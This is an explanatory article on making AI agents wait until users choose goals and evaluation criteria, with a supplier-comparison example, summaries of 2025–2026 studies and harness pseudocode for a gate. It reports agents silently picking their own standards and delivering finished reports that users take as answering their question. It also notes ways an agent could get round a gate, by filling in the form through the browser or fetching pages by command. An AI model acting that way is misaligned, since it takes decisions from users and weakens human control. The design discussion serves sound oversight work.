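# Requiring people to choose goals and evaluation criteria before an AI system proceeds

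## What it means to choose goals and criteria before an AI proceeds

Most AI tools start work as soon as a user types a request. A few first require the user to choose the goal of the work and the criteria for judging its result. This requirement matters most with agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out a task over many steps and decide what to look up and which tools to use. An agent that misreads the goal at the first step can complete all the others without anyone noticing the mistake.

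For example, a buyer at a small furniture workshop needs a new source of hinges and asks a research agent which of two suppliers is better. The buyer doesn't yet know that supplier A charges less and supplier B delivers on time more often. The agent will search the web and write a report with citations, but first it shows the buyer a short form with two questions: what does the workshop need from this purchase, and which criteria should the agent use to compare the suppliers? It starts searching only after the buyer has answered both.

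The form exists because the request is underspecified, meaning it leaves open choices that affect the result. "Better" could mean cheaper, more punctual, less likely to go bankrupt, or closer to the workshop.

### Goals, criteria, weights and approvals

A goal is the outcome the user wants from the work. The buyer may want to keep the assembly bench running through a busy autumn, or to reduce the cost of each cabinet. A criterion is a stated basis for judging whether a result is good or which option is better, such as the price per hinge or the share of orders that arrive on the agreed day. Someone still has to choose the criterion after choosing the goal. For example, the bench can stop because hinges arrive late or because they are faulty, so punctuality and defect rate are both relevant to keeping it running. A requirement is narrower than a goal or a criterion. It is the smallest condition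 on a result that someone can check by itself, such as "the report gives both prices with freight included."

Criteria also have weights, which set how much each one counts relative to the others. Suppose the agent scores the suppliers from 0 to 10, and A earns 9 for price and 5 for punctuality while B earns 6 and 9. If price carries 70 per cent of the weight, A wins by 7.8 to 6.9. If price carries 30 per cent, B wins by 8.1 to 6.2. The ranking changes when the weight on price crosses four sevenths, about 57 per cent. A buyer who names both criteria but not their weights therefore hasn't determined which supplier the agent should choose.

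Approving a plan or an action is different from choosing goals and criteria. The agent might propose a plan (read both catalogues, then trade reviews, then write two pages) and wait for the buyer to click "go ahead". Or it might ask permission for a single action, such as emailing supplier A for a quote. The buyer can approve either one before anyone has decided what "better" means.

*How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (Sharma and Suchdev, 2026) studies a close real counterpart of the hinge case. It draws on decision analysis, which treats choosing an objective and choosing how to measure performance on it as separate decisions. Sharma and Suchdev asked two agents to compare Microsoft and Alphabet with special attention to long-term growth, and six reports ranked the companies on growth. The four from an agent built on an OpenAI model took risk or predictability into account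 and put Microsoft first. The two from an agent built on an Anthropic model went by the pace of growth and put Alphabet first. Six reports are few, but they show that a user can state a priority and still leave the software to choose the standard that decides the ranking. The paper mentions a participant in an older study who complained that a navigation app announced the "best route" without explaining what made it best. It suggests that an agent could show its proposed criteria before the research begins, for the user to choose or revise. That is roughly the buyer's form, though Sharma and Suchdev did not build or test one.

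### Why approving a result is the weaker power

Without the form, the same agent might recommend supplier A based on price, in a report where every figure is correct. If the buyer accepts, they adopt price as the standard, perhaps without noticing. Refusing the recommendation leaves them with nothing to replace it. They may not even learn that punctuality was worth asking about, because the agent didn't need delivery records to compare prices.

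The person who sets the standard decides which facts about the suppliers the agent looks for and how any set of those facts leads to a recommendation. By the time someone is asked to approve a particular recommendation, those choices have already been made. The buyer could refuse it, explain why, and ask again, and after enough rounds would end up working out the standard anyway. But that takes time, and the buyer would be doing it with the first report already in mind.

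People who set a standard in advance still need to check the result before approving it, because an agent can accept the standard and then apply it badly. For instance, an agent given "on-time delivery" as its criterion might count dispatch dates instead of arrival dates, and only someone who looks at the result will catch the mistake.

Much of what passes for human oversight of AI consists only of checking the output afterwards. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that a person who understands nothing about an output can satisfy a rule that asks only for approval or rejection. He objects to approving an output whose grounds nobody could recover, but accepts that a one-word yes may follow real deliberation when the reasons are on record and the approver has read them. He also describes a division of labour he found workable, in which AI systems built an entire mobile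 application for him while he kept control of its purpose and never read the code. When the text on one screen was too small, he sent back the correction with the reason that people must take in this screen at a glance, and later choices had to be consistent with that reason. Lumbroso offers this as an illustration from one practitioner, with no comparison case. It shows that a person can keep control of the standards while delegating the implementation, but not how often this goes well.

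Other people seem to make a similar distinction. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged how much work an AI should do separately from who should keep authority over consequential decisions. Someone may be glad to let an AI handle every search and spreadsheet for the hinge purchase and still want to decide for themselves whether a late delivery is worse than an expensive one.

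### Epistemic agency, and why a right to refuse does not secure it

Philosophers and education researchers call what the buyer stands to lose epistemic agency, a person's ability to form, test and revise their own judgements, including the standards they judge by. Definitions vary in breadth. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, takes the term to concern people's control over how they form and revise their beliefs. Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, require more, namely a capacity to initiate, monitor, validate, coordinate and take responsibility for one's own production of knowledge. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) includes reliance in its definition, so that a person exercises epistemic agency partly by deferring to the right degree. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026)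 adopts the broad idea of bringing about epistemic change in a goal-directed way, but cautions that epistemologists still dispute the term's meaning and scope.

Some sceptics doubt that epistemic agency exists, because agency involves making one's own decisions and nobody can form a belief at will. In *On Exercising Epistemic Agency*, Simion contrasts this with the optimists' reply that agency requires only a capacity to act for reasons. The sceptics' objection is weaker for criteria than for beliefs. The buyer can decide that punctuality will count for more than price, even though the buyer cannot decide to believe that supplier B is punctual.

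A right to accept or reject would not be enough to protect this ability, because a reasoned refusal depends on criteria and evidence. If the tool has supplied both, the buyer can only refuse on a hunch or redo the comparison from scratch. Coeckelbergh makes the general point with the example of Claire, who grew up among racists and later learns that science does not support her beliefs. She is free to change her mind, but doing so becomes harder if the systems around her keep showing her voices that agree with her and suggestive correlations. He compares the effect to a nudge, which steers a choice without forbidding any option.

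Cabitza and Colombo (2026) argue in *Beyond Epistemia* that systems should be designed to give users more than a formal right to approve or reject. They say users need support in comparing claims with evidence, revising both the machine's text and their own, asking for another interpretation, and giving reasons for accepting, rejecting or suspending judgement. They contrast a clinician who consults a general-purpose language model alone with one who reaches the same model through a system that retrieves the relevant guideline passages, displays conflicts between sources and requires a countersignature before anything enters the patient's record. Both clinicians can reject the model's answer, but the second has evidence at hand to justify doing so.

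This argument also applies to the form in the hinge case. A buyer who clicks the first criterion on the list to make the form go away has formally made a choice but has done little to direct the search. Choosing before the search puts the buyer in a better position than approving after it, but this helps only if the buyer actually considers the criteria.

Another reason to let users set the standards is that ready-made ones may not fit them. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a couple on a long European holiday who skipped the opera because it would not give them enough steps on their Fitbits. He guesses that they never consciously decided that step counts mattered more. Nguyen argues that such people have outsourced the ongoing work of putting their values into exact terms, so they no longer adjust those terms to their own experience. A standard supplier scorecard has the same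 weakness on a smaller scale, since it cannot reflect that this workshop has no storeroom and needs hinges in small, frequent batches. The argument matters far more for choosing a child's school or a patient's treatment than for buying hinges, about which few people have deep values.

### The case for handing standards over

A respectable tradition, however, recommends deference. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, observes that people hold countless beliefs for which they personally have no evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He argues that a layperson can hold such a belief rationally by having good reason to think that an expert has good reason for it, even if the layperson could not follow the expert's grounds. Someone who insisted on intellectual independence in everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred. Checking one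 expert by asking others does not restore independence, because it means relying on those experts too. *Facing Epistemic Authorities* goes further, holding that people should typically defer to experts without using any of their own reasons about the subject.

If Hardwig is right about doctors and physicists, the same reasoning applies, for many questions, to a research agent with a good record. But he limits his argument to propositions for which there is evidence, and only part of the hinge comparison consists of those. Supplier B's record of meeting 96 per cent of its delivery dates and the cost of a day's idle bench are matters of evidence. Whether the owner would rather pay a little more every month or run a small risk of one very bad week is a preference, and the agent's record of getting facts right gives no assurance that it shares that preference. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026)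 lists this as one of the ways delegated tasks differ, since success criteria may depend more on preference or more on objective fact. The more the criteria depend on fact, the stronger the case for leaving them to whoever knows most.

The division between criteria and facts is not clear-cut, because experts also know which criteria matter. An experienced purchaser would ask how many openings a hinge survives before it sags, but a newcomer might never think of it. A newcomer who has to write the criteria alone could end up with a worse comparison than one who left them to the agent. This is the most serious objection to a compulsory choice, and philosophical arguments about agency do not answer it.

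Defenders of epistemic agency mostly accept that people need to rely on AI. Kuhn and colleagues think handing over routine work is generally fine, but worry about handing over the reasoning that understanding depends on. Cabitza and Colombo say that permanent distrust would make a system unusable, and that agency does not mean controlling every operation manually. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, note that delegating technical judgement to an AI does not by itself determine who should set goals. They want systems to preserve people's informed choices to stop or to delegate, but do not assume that people must permanently keep authority over every AI activity.

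That view requires only that users know when they have delegated the choice of a standard. The buyer's form could include the option "use the criteria a purchasing specialist would use, and show them to me". A buyer who picks it has delegated the criteria on purpose and can still object to them, whereas one whose agent silently settled on price has delegated them without having had the chance to decide. A stricter position would rule out delegating certain steps altogether.

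### Three ways to get the choice made first

A tool designer or user who wants the criteria settled before the search can choose among three arrangements, each of which depends on something different.

A gate is a point at which the software will not continue until the user has made a required choice. It belongs to the harness, the ordinary program around a language model that passes it inputs, runs its tools and controls when it may act. In the hinge case the harness keeps the search tool switched off while the criteria field is empty, whatever text the model produces in the meantime. The arrangement depends on program code, and it fails if the code has a hole in it or lets a meaningless answer through. It also gives power to whoever writes the code. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) describes decisions about who clicks, who decides and who sees what as governance choices embedded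 in an interface, which managers, vendors and technical teams often make before workers have any say. (Software teams sometimes put gates on themselves as well: *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) proposes one that obliges a team to justify using an agent at all before it commits to building one.)

A conversational instruction is a request, typed by the user or set in advance by the developer, that the model ask or wait before acting. The buyer might write "ask me what I mean by better before you search". Writing this takes seconds and needs no programmer. But the model can still use the search tool at any time, so it pauses only if it follows the instruction.

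User discipline is a person's habit of setting goals and criteria when the tool doesn't require it. For example, a buyer might write down "punctuality first, then price" before opening the agent. This works with any software, but it depends on the buyer still doing it when tired or busy.

Designers of AI tools can try to shape people's habits or build in a stop, a choice that clinicians faced well before them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes two kinds of remedy for diagnostic error: teaching clinicians about the traps in their own reasoning, and cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that make people reason about a task before they can go on, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Pilots' checklists before take-off serve a similar purpose. Buçinca and colleagues applied forcing functions to AI advice and tested in an experiment whether they reduced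 overreliance, the acceptance of AI output that is wrong or unsuitable. Requiring people to choose first also has roots in mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the machine may take the next step, so designers must decide when the machine should act, interrupt or hold back. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives a recent formal version of that decision, in which holding back is an option on equal terms with acting, and doing more than the task warrants counts as a loss. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) predates both developments in AI. Licklider expected people to set the goals, determine the criteria and perform the evaluations while computers did the routine work, although he added "at least in the early years" to the part about goals. He also wrote that many problems are very hard to think through in advance and easier to solve by guided trial and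 error, with the computer exposing flaws along the way, which is a difficulty for any tool that demands the standard first. The buyer, for example, may discover what "better" means only on seeing the delivery records. Researchers now use the term criteria drift for this kind of change in people's criteria as they look at results.

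## What AI systems do when the user has not chosen the criteria

An agent that receives no criterion still has to use one, because it cannot call one supplier better than another without a basis for comparison. Suppose the buyer asks only for a "better" supplier, and the agent shows no form and has no instruction to ask first. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the agent will usually choose a standard itself, finish the work and deliver a report that looks complete.

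### How two agents judged growth and resilience

Sharma and Suchdev's comparison of Microsoft and Alphabet shows this most directly, and it included more than the six growth rankings. They gave both agents the same base request, to compare the companies as businesses over the next five years and cite sources. In a second version of the prompt, they added a request for "special attention to long-term growth potential", and in a third, they requested the same attention to "long-term business resilience". They ran each version six times with each agent, for a total of 36 runs.

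No agent asked what growth or resilience meant, and every run produced a finished report. Of the 24 reports written under a stated priority, 21 organised their analysis around it. The other three, all from growth runs, covered growth and resilience equally. A user skimming for the requested topic would almost always have found it, but the standards used for the rankings varied much more.

| Priority in the prompt | Agent built on an OpenAI model | Agent built on an Anthropic model |
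|---|---|---|
| Growth | 4 of 6 ranked Microsoft higher on growth, allowing for risk or predictability | 2 of 6 ranked Alphabet higher on growth, by its pace |
| Resilience | 6 of 6 ranked Microsoft more resilient, as less exposed to economic and advertising cycles | 3 of 6 ranked Microsoft more resilient, citing its credit ratings |
| None | 1 of 6 ranked Microsoft more resilient | 1 of 6 ranked Alphabet higher on growth, by its pace |

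When prompted about resilience, the agents gave the same answer for different reasons, whereas they had disagreed on growth. They also applied some standards regardless of the prompt. The Anthropic-based agent also ranked Alphabet higher on growth in one of its resilience reports, again judging by the pace of growth. Under every prompt, most of the OpenAI-based agent's reports described Microsoft as safer or more predictable.

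In at least one case, the evidence an agent gathered matched the standard it used. In four resilience runs, the Anthropic-based agent searched for credit ratings, cited pages that listed them and used them to judge the companies. No other report mentioned credit ratings, so nothing in those reports would prompt a reader to ask whether they matter.

The experiment was small. It covered one task on one day, and only six of the twelve growth reports named a winner. If the choice of agent made no difference, the four reports that picked Microsoft and the two that picked Alphabet would still divide this neatly between the agents by chance one time in fifteen. Adding the two growth rankings from the other prompts lowers that chance to one in seventy. But Sharma and Suchdev chose some of the criteria to track after looking at the data, so neither figure is a proper test.

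The agents differed in more than their models. The OpenAI-based agent opened company documents and searched inside them, and 94 per cent of its citations were to the same nine documents. The Anthropic-based agent wrote from search results without opening any pages and cited about 35 sources per report. Its model also ran at a higher reasoning setting. Any of these differences might explain the different standards. Sharma and Suchdev did not ask any users what they would have meant by growth, so the results cannot show that either reading was wrong.

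### A ranking that changes with the meaning of growth

An example with invented numbers shows how different suppliers can come first in two correct reports. The furniture workshop plans to expand, and the buyer asks the agent to pay special attention to how fast each supplier's hinge production will grow. Supplier A is building a second plant. If it opens on time, A's output will grow by 30 per cent a year, and if it doesn't, output will shrink by 6 per cent a year. Supplier B adds one machine at a time and will grow by either 10 or 6 per cent a year. For each supplier, the two outcomes are equally likely.

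If growth means pace, the agent compares averages. A's average is 12 per cent and B's is 8, so A wins.

If growth means pace adjusted for risk, the agent has to subtract something for uncertainty. One common measure is the standard deviation, which for two equally likely outcomes is half the distance between them: 18 points for A and 2 for B. Suppose the agent subtracts half the standard deviation from each average. B then scores higher, with 8 − 1 = 7 against 12 − 9 = 3 for A.

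The phrase "adjusted for risk" still doesn't specify how much weight to give risk, and the suppliers' figures can't settle that. If *k* is the share of the standard deviation that the agent subtracts, A scores 12 − 18*k* and B scores 8 − 2*k*, so A ranks first when *k* is below 0.25 and B when it is above. A workshop that could easily buy elsewhere if A's plant failed might reasonably choose a *k* near zero, whereas one about to sign a five-year exclusive contract would want a higher one.

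### Why the user may not notice

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates requests that have several competing readings from requests that are clear but leave out something needed to answer them. A careful reader can find competing readings in the request itself, but nothing in the request shows that information is missing. A model can silently assume the missing details and produce a confident answer. In a long conversation, an early assumption affects every later step, and the user may see its effect only in the final answer.

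Checking the citations does not help much. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent. In 176 cases, a researcher's final question contained information missing from the first version. In a third of these, the missing information included preferences, a category that includes evaluation criteria and the desired format. They then removed details of this kind from benchmark questions and gave three agents both the full and the vague versions.

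Leaving even one detail out of a question, such as the scope or a technical term, significantly reduced how well the agents' answers met the needs expressed in the full question. The agents' search queries also drew less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training. But the two agents whose citations could be checked still cited documents that supported their claims about as often as they did with the full question. A buyer could therefore find that every source cited in a supplier report supports its claim and still have a report that answers a different question from the one they had in mind.

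Users can also overlook a condition missing from their instructions in other kinds of task, because the work looks finished. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory, and blurred or withheld different parts of the instructions. When the goal was unclear, the task completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points, which a user would soon notice. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73.0 points.

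Part of that drop comes from the design, because the tasks offered tools that broke the rules and the graders held agents to rules that some prompts had left out. The constraints, such as access restrictions, also differ from standards of comparison. But a criterion resembles a constraint in that an agent can finish the job without knowing it.

The buyer might run the agent several times and look for disagreement, expecting an open question to produce varied answers. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this idea on short programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. Answers did vary more on average, but on between 50.3 and 73.0 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, all ten programs that a model wrote behaved identically. Similarly, all six resilience reports from Sharma and Suchdev's OpenAI-based agent compared exposure to economic cycles.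 Someone who saw only those six could easily conclude that this is what resilience means.

### Whether search agents notice that something is missing

Two benchmarks let agents ask the user questions and record whether they do. Each of the 210 questions in *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an obscure target using only features it shares with something better known. One describes Hornussen, a Swiss team sport, in terms that also fit baseball. The agent can search, ask the user a question or give its answer. A language model playing the user has the distinguishing details and replies yes, no or "I don't know".

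GPT-5, the best of 17 models tested on questions with missing details, answered 13.73 per cent correctly. When it received those details at the start, it answered 67.88 per cent correctly, so it could usually answer once it knew what the question meant. Models asked for clarification in anywhere from 0.25 to 74 per cent of rounds, but the one that asked most got only about 7 per cent of its answers right because the clarifications it requested were seldom useful. Two commercial research products scored 10 per cent or less.

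These figures describe models from 2025, and Deng and colleagues deliberately made the questions hard by revising any that at least two of three test models could answer without asking the user for more information. The missing information was about which thing the user meant, and agents might do better or worse when it is the user's evaluation criteria.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the buyer's case. Its benchmark, DiscoBench, contains 211 multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 points at which the agent needs clarification. At 53 of those points, the question leaves the evaluation or ranking standard open. Models had more trouble detecting these gaps than factual errors in the question. When a standard is missing, the agent can follow one plausible reading to the end without meeting the conflicting search results that a false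 statement would produce.

The best model answered 43.1 per cent of the questions correctly when the prompt didn't warn it about ambiguity, and 71.4 per cent when the ambiguity was removed. It asked 0.84 clarifying questions per task, although the tasks contained about 2.2 unclear points on average. Reminding models to ask helped most of them somewhat. Agents that guessed immediately at unclear points got past 56.5 per cent of them. Those that searched repeatedly and then guessed did slightly worse, at 51.9 per cent, while those that searched and then asked got past 93.4 per cent.

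Tao and colleagues suggest that the repeated searches often meant the agent had already found several candidates and kept looking when it should have asked the user. It could not have learned from the web which one the user meant. Asking probably helps less outside the benchmark, because the simulated user always had a clue prepared, and a real buyer may have no ready answer about how to weigh price against punctuality. DiscoBench also leaves out subjective preferences, which make up much of what people mean by criteria.

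### How much of the goal the model supplies

Readers may be able to tell what standard a final report uses but not who introduced it. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents CoTrace, a tool that traces who introduced the standard through the conversation. CoTrace treats a goal as a desired outcome plus a set of requirements.

Language models do the labelling in three steps, and a calculation follows. First, a model splits every message into small actions and marks each as shaping the goal, carrying it out, or neither. Next, a model lists the requirements and notes which action created, revised or deleted each one. A model then scores how strongly earlier actions influenced each requirement, with 1 to 3 for indirect influence, 4 or 5 for direct influence and 0 for none. Actions in the message that introduced the requirement get the full 5. A speaker's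 contribution to a requirement is the sum of these scores:

M(p, r) = Σ I(a → r), added up over every action *a* by speaker *p*.

A speaker's share in setting the goal is that speaker's portion of the total score for shaping actions alone. Suppose the buyer writes "we can't have the bench stop this autumn" and the agent replies that a supplier must deliver 95 per cent of orders on time. If the buyer's remark scores 2 as indirect influence and the agent's reply scores 5, the agent contributed 5 of the 7 points for that requirement, or 71 per cent.

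Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Models accounted for 11 to 26 per cent of the goal-shaping, depending on the type of task, and for nearly all of the execution. They rarely set the overall outcome, contributed more to its parts, and contributed most to individual requirements, the level at which "a reliable supplier" would be defined as a percentage of orders delivered on time. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. Users tended to state broad aims, while models added technical constraints, assumptions about the computing environment and checks for correctness.

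The exact percentages depend on which model does the labelling. One author checked samples by hand and judged between 92 and 97 per cent of the labels correct. But a small alternative model, Llama-3.1-8B, attributed 77 per cent of requirements to the assistant, compared with 37 per cent for the main labelling model. Larger alternatives agreed more closely with the main model. The broad pattern seems more reliable. When Kim and colleagues deliberately corrupted up to 30 per cent of the labels, users still did most of the shaping and the models' share still rose with specificity in every trial.

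A more important limit for unstated criteria is that CoTrace counts only requirements that somebody puts into words. An agent that silently compared suppliers on price would add nothing to the count. In chat conversations, the assistant created 33 per cent of the requirements in academic writing, 38 per cent in planning and 47 per cent in data analysis. In logs from agents that could act without first sending a message, the figures were 5, 18 and 6 per cent. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that agents show less initiative in shaping goals. It could also mean that agents state fewer of their choices, which would fit the higher share found in simulations when the assistant had to speak before acting.

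When a user's request is vague, the model sets more of the requirements itself. In simulated sessions on writing, travel planning and data analysis, language models played both user and assistant. The assistant created 30.65 per cent of the requirements in ordinary sessions and 69.64 per cent when the simulated user was told to act unsure of its preferences. In one session, the user suggested that two navigation problems "might be relevant" to a literature review, and the assistant decided, among other things, that the section must be a single narrative without subheadings. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the overall increase was 39 points but the increases within the two software settings were only 32 and 18 points. Real people who are unsure might also object more than a simulated user does.

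Kim and colleagues showed ten frequent AI users an analysis of a trip they had just planned with a model. Nine said it helped them notice things about the collaboration they had missed. One agreed with the plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions." Participants lowered their rating of their own share of the execution by 1.8 points on a five-point scale.

Participants' ratings of who had shaped the goals moved in both directions. Ratings of the model's part changed by an average of 1.6 points, ignoring direction, but the net change was a fall of 0.4. Measured against the tool's account, participants had misjudged the model's influence but had not consistently underestimated it. The scores on the screen may also have swayed their ratings. One participant objected that the tool gave no credit for the thinking involved in choosing among the assistant's suggestions.

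### When filling in is harmless

Nobody can state every criterion, and a tool that asked about all of them would be useless. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, describe a gap that agents filled well. They asked coding agents to divide the leg movements of fruit flies into phases when the leg is on the ground and phases when it is lifted, without explaining how to tell these apart from the tracking data. In 10 of 12 runs the agents' final programs measured leg movement relative to the fly's body, which is a sensible way to do it. A biologist would have gained little from a form asking about this. (Most of the runs still failed the accuracy test, so a sensible interpretation did not guarantee a good result.)

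The same agents did badly when they had to devise their own measure of success. In one task, they had to track whole flies through a video and judge their own attempts without any correct answers. None of the runs passed, and in six of the eight runs with several attempts, the agent submitted a worse solution than one it had already produced. On a related task with a defined error measure, the agent submitted its best attempt in nine of the eleven runs with several attempts. Horstmann and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the missing criterion, although tracking whole flies also required visual judgement, at which these agents were weak.

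It therefore seems safe for an AI system to fill in missing criteria when competent people would choose the same ones. Doing so also does little harm when the plausible standards all lead to the same choice, as they did for Sharma and Suchdev's resilience rankings. An agent could check for this by scoring the options under each standard and reporting whether the top option changes. It does change in the example of the growing suppliers, so the buyer needs to choose the standard.

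Adding more requirements does not solve the problem by itself. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, the number of requirements created in a session was unrelated to output quality, with a correlation of −0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. The final outputs met 75.1 per cent of the requirements the assistant introduced and 62.7 per cent of those the user introduced. However, the assistant had fulfilled about a third of its own requirements in the same turn in which it introduced them, and excluding these lowers its figure to 61.5 per cent.

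The quality scores covered only the writing and data-analysis tasks. They were based on a fixed rubric and a known correct finding, so they cannot show whether a result suited the person who asked for it.

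## How software makes the next step wait for a human choice

An agent can set its own standard because nothing in the software stops it. A language model cannot search the web or open a file on its own. It writes a request that names a tool and its inputs, and the harness, the software around the model, controls whether that tool runs. Every tool-using agent already has this step, so a few lines of ordinary code can add a gate there that holds back every request until the user has chosen the goal and the criteria.

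### The parts of a gate

The harness can trigger the gate at events it can detect without judgement, such as the start of a task or the first attempt to search. A designer could instead trigger the gate only when a request looks underspecified, which would spare users a form they don't need. But then a model has to notice that information is missing, and the search agents that Tao and colleagues tested often failed to ask when something was unclear.

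The designer also decides what the user must supply. The buyer comparing hinge suppliers has to give a goal, at least one criterion and, if there are several criteria, their weights. The harness then checks that the goal isn't blank and that the weights add up to 100. Those checks are easy to code, but it's hard to check whether the buyer gave the goal and weights any thought.

Where the harness stores the entry affects who can change it. If the criteria are only a line in the conversation, the model can write another. If they are in a file in the agent's working folder, an agent with permission to edit files can change them. A strict gate therefore needs a store that the user's form can write to and the agent can only read. Some products share this control between user and model. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a feature of the company's coding agent that stores an objective in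 a record attached to one conversation. The model can create the record and mark it complete when the evidence supports that, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear it.

Once the software accepts a user's entry, it might let the agent run one search, complete the whole comparison, or do everything for that user from then on. If one entry permits too much, the agent can again proceed using criteria the user didn't choose for the task. For example, a buyer who put punctuality first for hinges may care mostly about price when buying varnish, but the agent would never ask.

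The gate should also record who entered the criteria and when, what the form suggested, and which steps the agent took under that version of the criteria. Someone reading the supplier report months later can then see whether the buyer typed "on-time delivery" or left a suggested answer in place.

### A gate in pseudocode

In the sketch below, the harness runs the first function before every tool call and before it shows any report. The second function runs only when a signed-in person presses the button on the form.

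```
before_step(step, task):
    record = criteria_store.latest(task)      # the model can read this, not write it

    if record is missing or record.author is not task.user:
        log(task, step, "refused")
        open_criteria_form(task.user)
        return REFUSE("The user has not chosen the criteria yet.")

    log(task, step, "allowed", record.version)
    return ALLOW

on_form_submitted(form, person, task):
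    if form.goal is blank or form.criteria is empty:
        return show_error("Give a goal and at least one criterion.")
    if sum(form.weights) is not 100:
        return show_error("The weights must add up to 100.")
    criteria_store.add_version(task, author = person, form, time_now)
```

Suppose the buyer asks which hinge supplier is better, and the model requests a search for supplier A's prices. The harness finds no criteria record, so it refuses the search and opens the form. The model receives the refusal as text. If it then tries another action, such as opening supplier B's website, it gets the same refusal. Writing "the user wants the lowest price" in the conversation has no effect, because the harness checks only the store for a criteria record.

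The buyer enters "keep the assembly bench running through the autumn" as the goal and gives on-time delivery a weight of 70 and price a weight of 40. The form rejects the entry because the weights add up to 110. The buyer lowers price to 30, the harness saves version 1, and the next search goes through. With the scores used earlier, these weights put supplier B first. If the buyer later reopens the gate and changes the weights, the harness saves version 2 and keeps version 1.

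The first function blocks everything, which is safer than a list of forbidden tools. An agent barred only from the search tool could still fetch the same web pages by running commands on a computer. The final report also counts as a step, because the model could otherwise recommend a supplier from what it learned in training, without using any tool. A designer can exempt some tools so that the agent can read about hinges and suggest criteria, but that reading may influence the buyer's choices.

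An agent that controls the buyer's own browser could still fill in the form and press the button, so the form has to be somewhere the agent cannot reach. The gate also cannot make the agent apply the criteria well after letting it proceed, although the harness can help by including the record in the model's input at every step.

Developers can build such a gate with existing tools. In its guide to user input for Claude agents, Anthropic describes a hook, which is code the developer writes and the harness runs before a tool call. The hook can deny a call even if the permission settings allow it. It can also defer the call, so the program can shut down and resume the saved session when the buyer returns to the form.

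### What the harness can check

The pseudocode accepts any text as a goal, so a buyer in a hurry could type "x" and go on. Testing only for a filled field allows this, but it never rejects a serious answer. Stricter tests are possible, though people can pass all of them without thinking.

A choice among options gives the agent an answer it can use and may show the user a criterion they hadn't considered. But the user can also click the first option without considering the others, and some designs make this very easy. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* explains Spec Kit, a set of commands for specifying software before a coding agent writes it. One command looks for gaps in the specification. According to the copy of its instructions in SkillsMP's *speckit-clarify*, the agent marks each aspect of the specification as clear, partial or missing and asks at most five questions, one at a time. It recommends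 an answer to each multiple-choice question, and the user can accept by replying "yes" or "recommended", so five such replies can complete the step.

Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon Web Services, has an optional analysis that turns each problem it finds in the requirements into a question with two answers. According to Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, the user can pick an answer or let a language-model critic pick one. If the critic picks, the requirements become more exact without a person deciding what they should be.

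Requiring a written reason demands more of people, because a buyer who has to explain why punctuality outranks price must connect that criterion to the workshop's situation, or at least invent a connection. The harness can enforce a minimum length, but this encourages padding, and the buyer can have a chatbot write a paragraph of reasons in seconds.

The harness could also pass the text to a classifier, a program (possibly a second language model) that sorts entries into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It could reject "x" and accept "late hinges stop the bench". But it might also reject "price" from an experienced purchaser who means exactly that, and accept fluent text that nobody thought about.

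*Vibe Compiler* (Mizoguchi, Aburatani and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that helps researchers turn a rough idea into the argument of a paper. It checks the draft against 16 required slots, including who benefits, what the method assumes and where existing methods fall short. The draft passes only when every slot is filled, and for each unfilled slot the system asks a question instead of making a correction. One of the researchers submitted an idea about why composing problems helps people learn. The system asked why existing models were insufficient, who would benefit and what the new model should be called, and the answers became part of the paper's argument.

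A check that only counts filled slots can pass a bad introduction. Mizoguchi and colleagues give the example of one that states a requirement, a system, its functions and its method, but not why anyone needs the system. They therefore also treat a slot as unfilled when its content doesn't fit the other slots, for instance when a paper criticises existing methods for their cost but presents better accuracy as its novelty. A similar check on the hinge form would flag a form in which the buyer wants to keep the bench running but lists price as the only criterion.

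Even this check cannot establish that a person did the thinking. An early draft of the *Vibe Compiler* paper met almost all the requirements, although the researchers had delegated the work to AI without using human judgement to evaluate it. They conclude that a reader cannot tell who judged what from the finished text, only from a record made during the work.

In the terms used here, the prototype is a conversational instruction, not a gate. Its developers loaded seven kinds of documents into Google's NotebookLM, combined it with the Gemini model, and gave the system a role description at startup. Whether it rejects an incomplete idea depends on the model following that description. The evidence comes from the developers' own use of the system, and they have no controlled data on whether it improves users' judgement.

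A reasonable compromise for the hinge buyer is a form that flags an apparent mismatch once and then accepts the buyer's response. This would catch some careless entries without giving a classifier the final decision about what the workshop wants.

### Steps that people must take by definition

Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, start from the procedure instead of the form. They look for steps that would no longer count as properly done if a person delegated them, and call these non-delegable junctures.

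Their example is qualitative content analysis, a research method in which people sort passages of text into categories. A researcher with forty interviews about late deliveries might write a codebook with categories such as "blames the haulier" and "blames own planning", then mark every passage that fits one of them. Lehle and Kaesmayr identify three junctures in this method:

1. **Choosing the background knowledge.** A person decides which concepts from the field are relevant and stamps that version of the collection as authoritative. No agent can consult it without the stamp.
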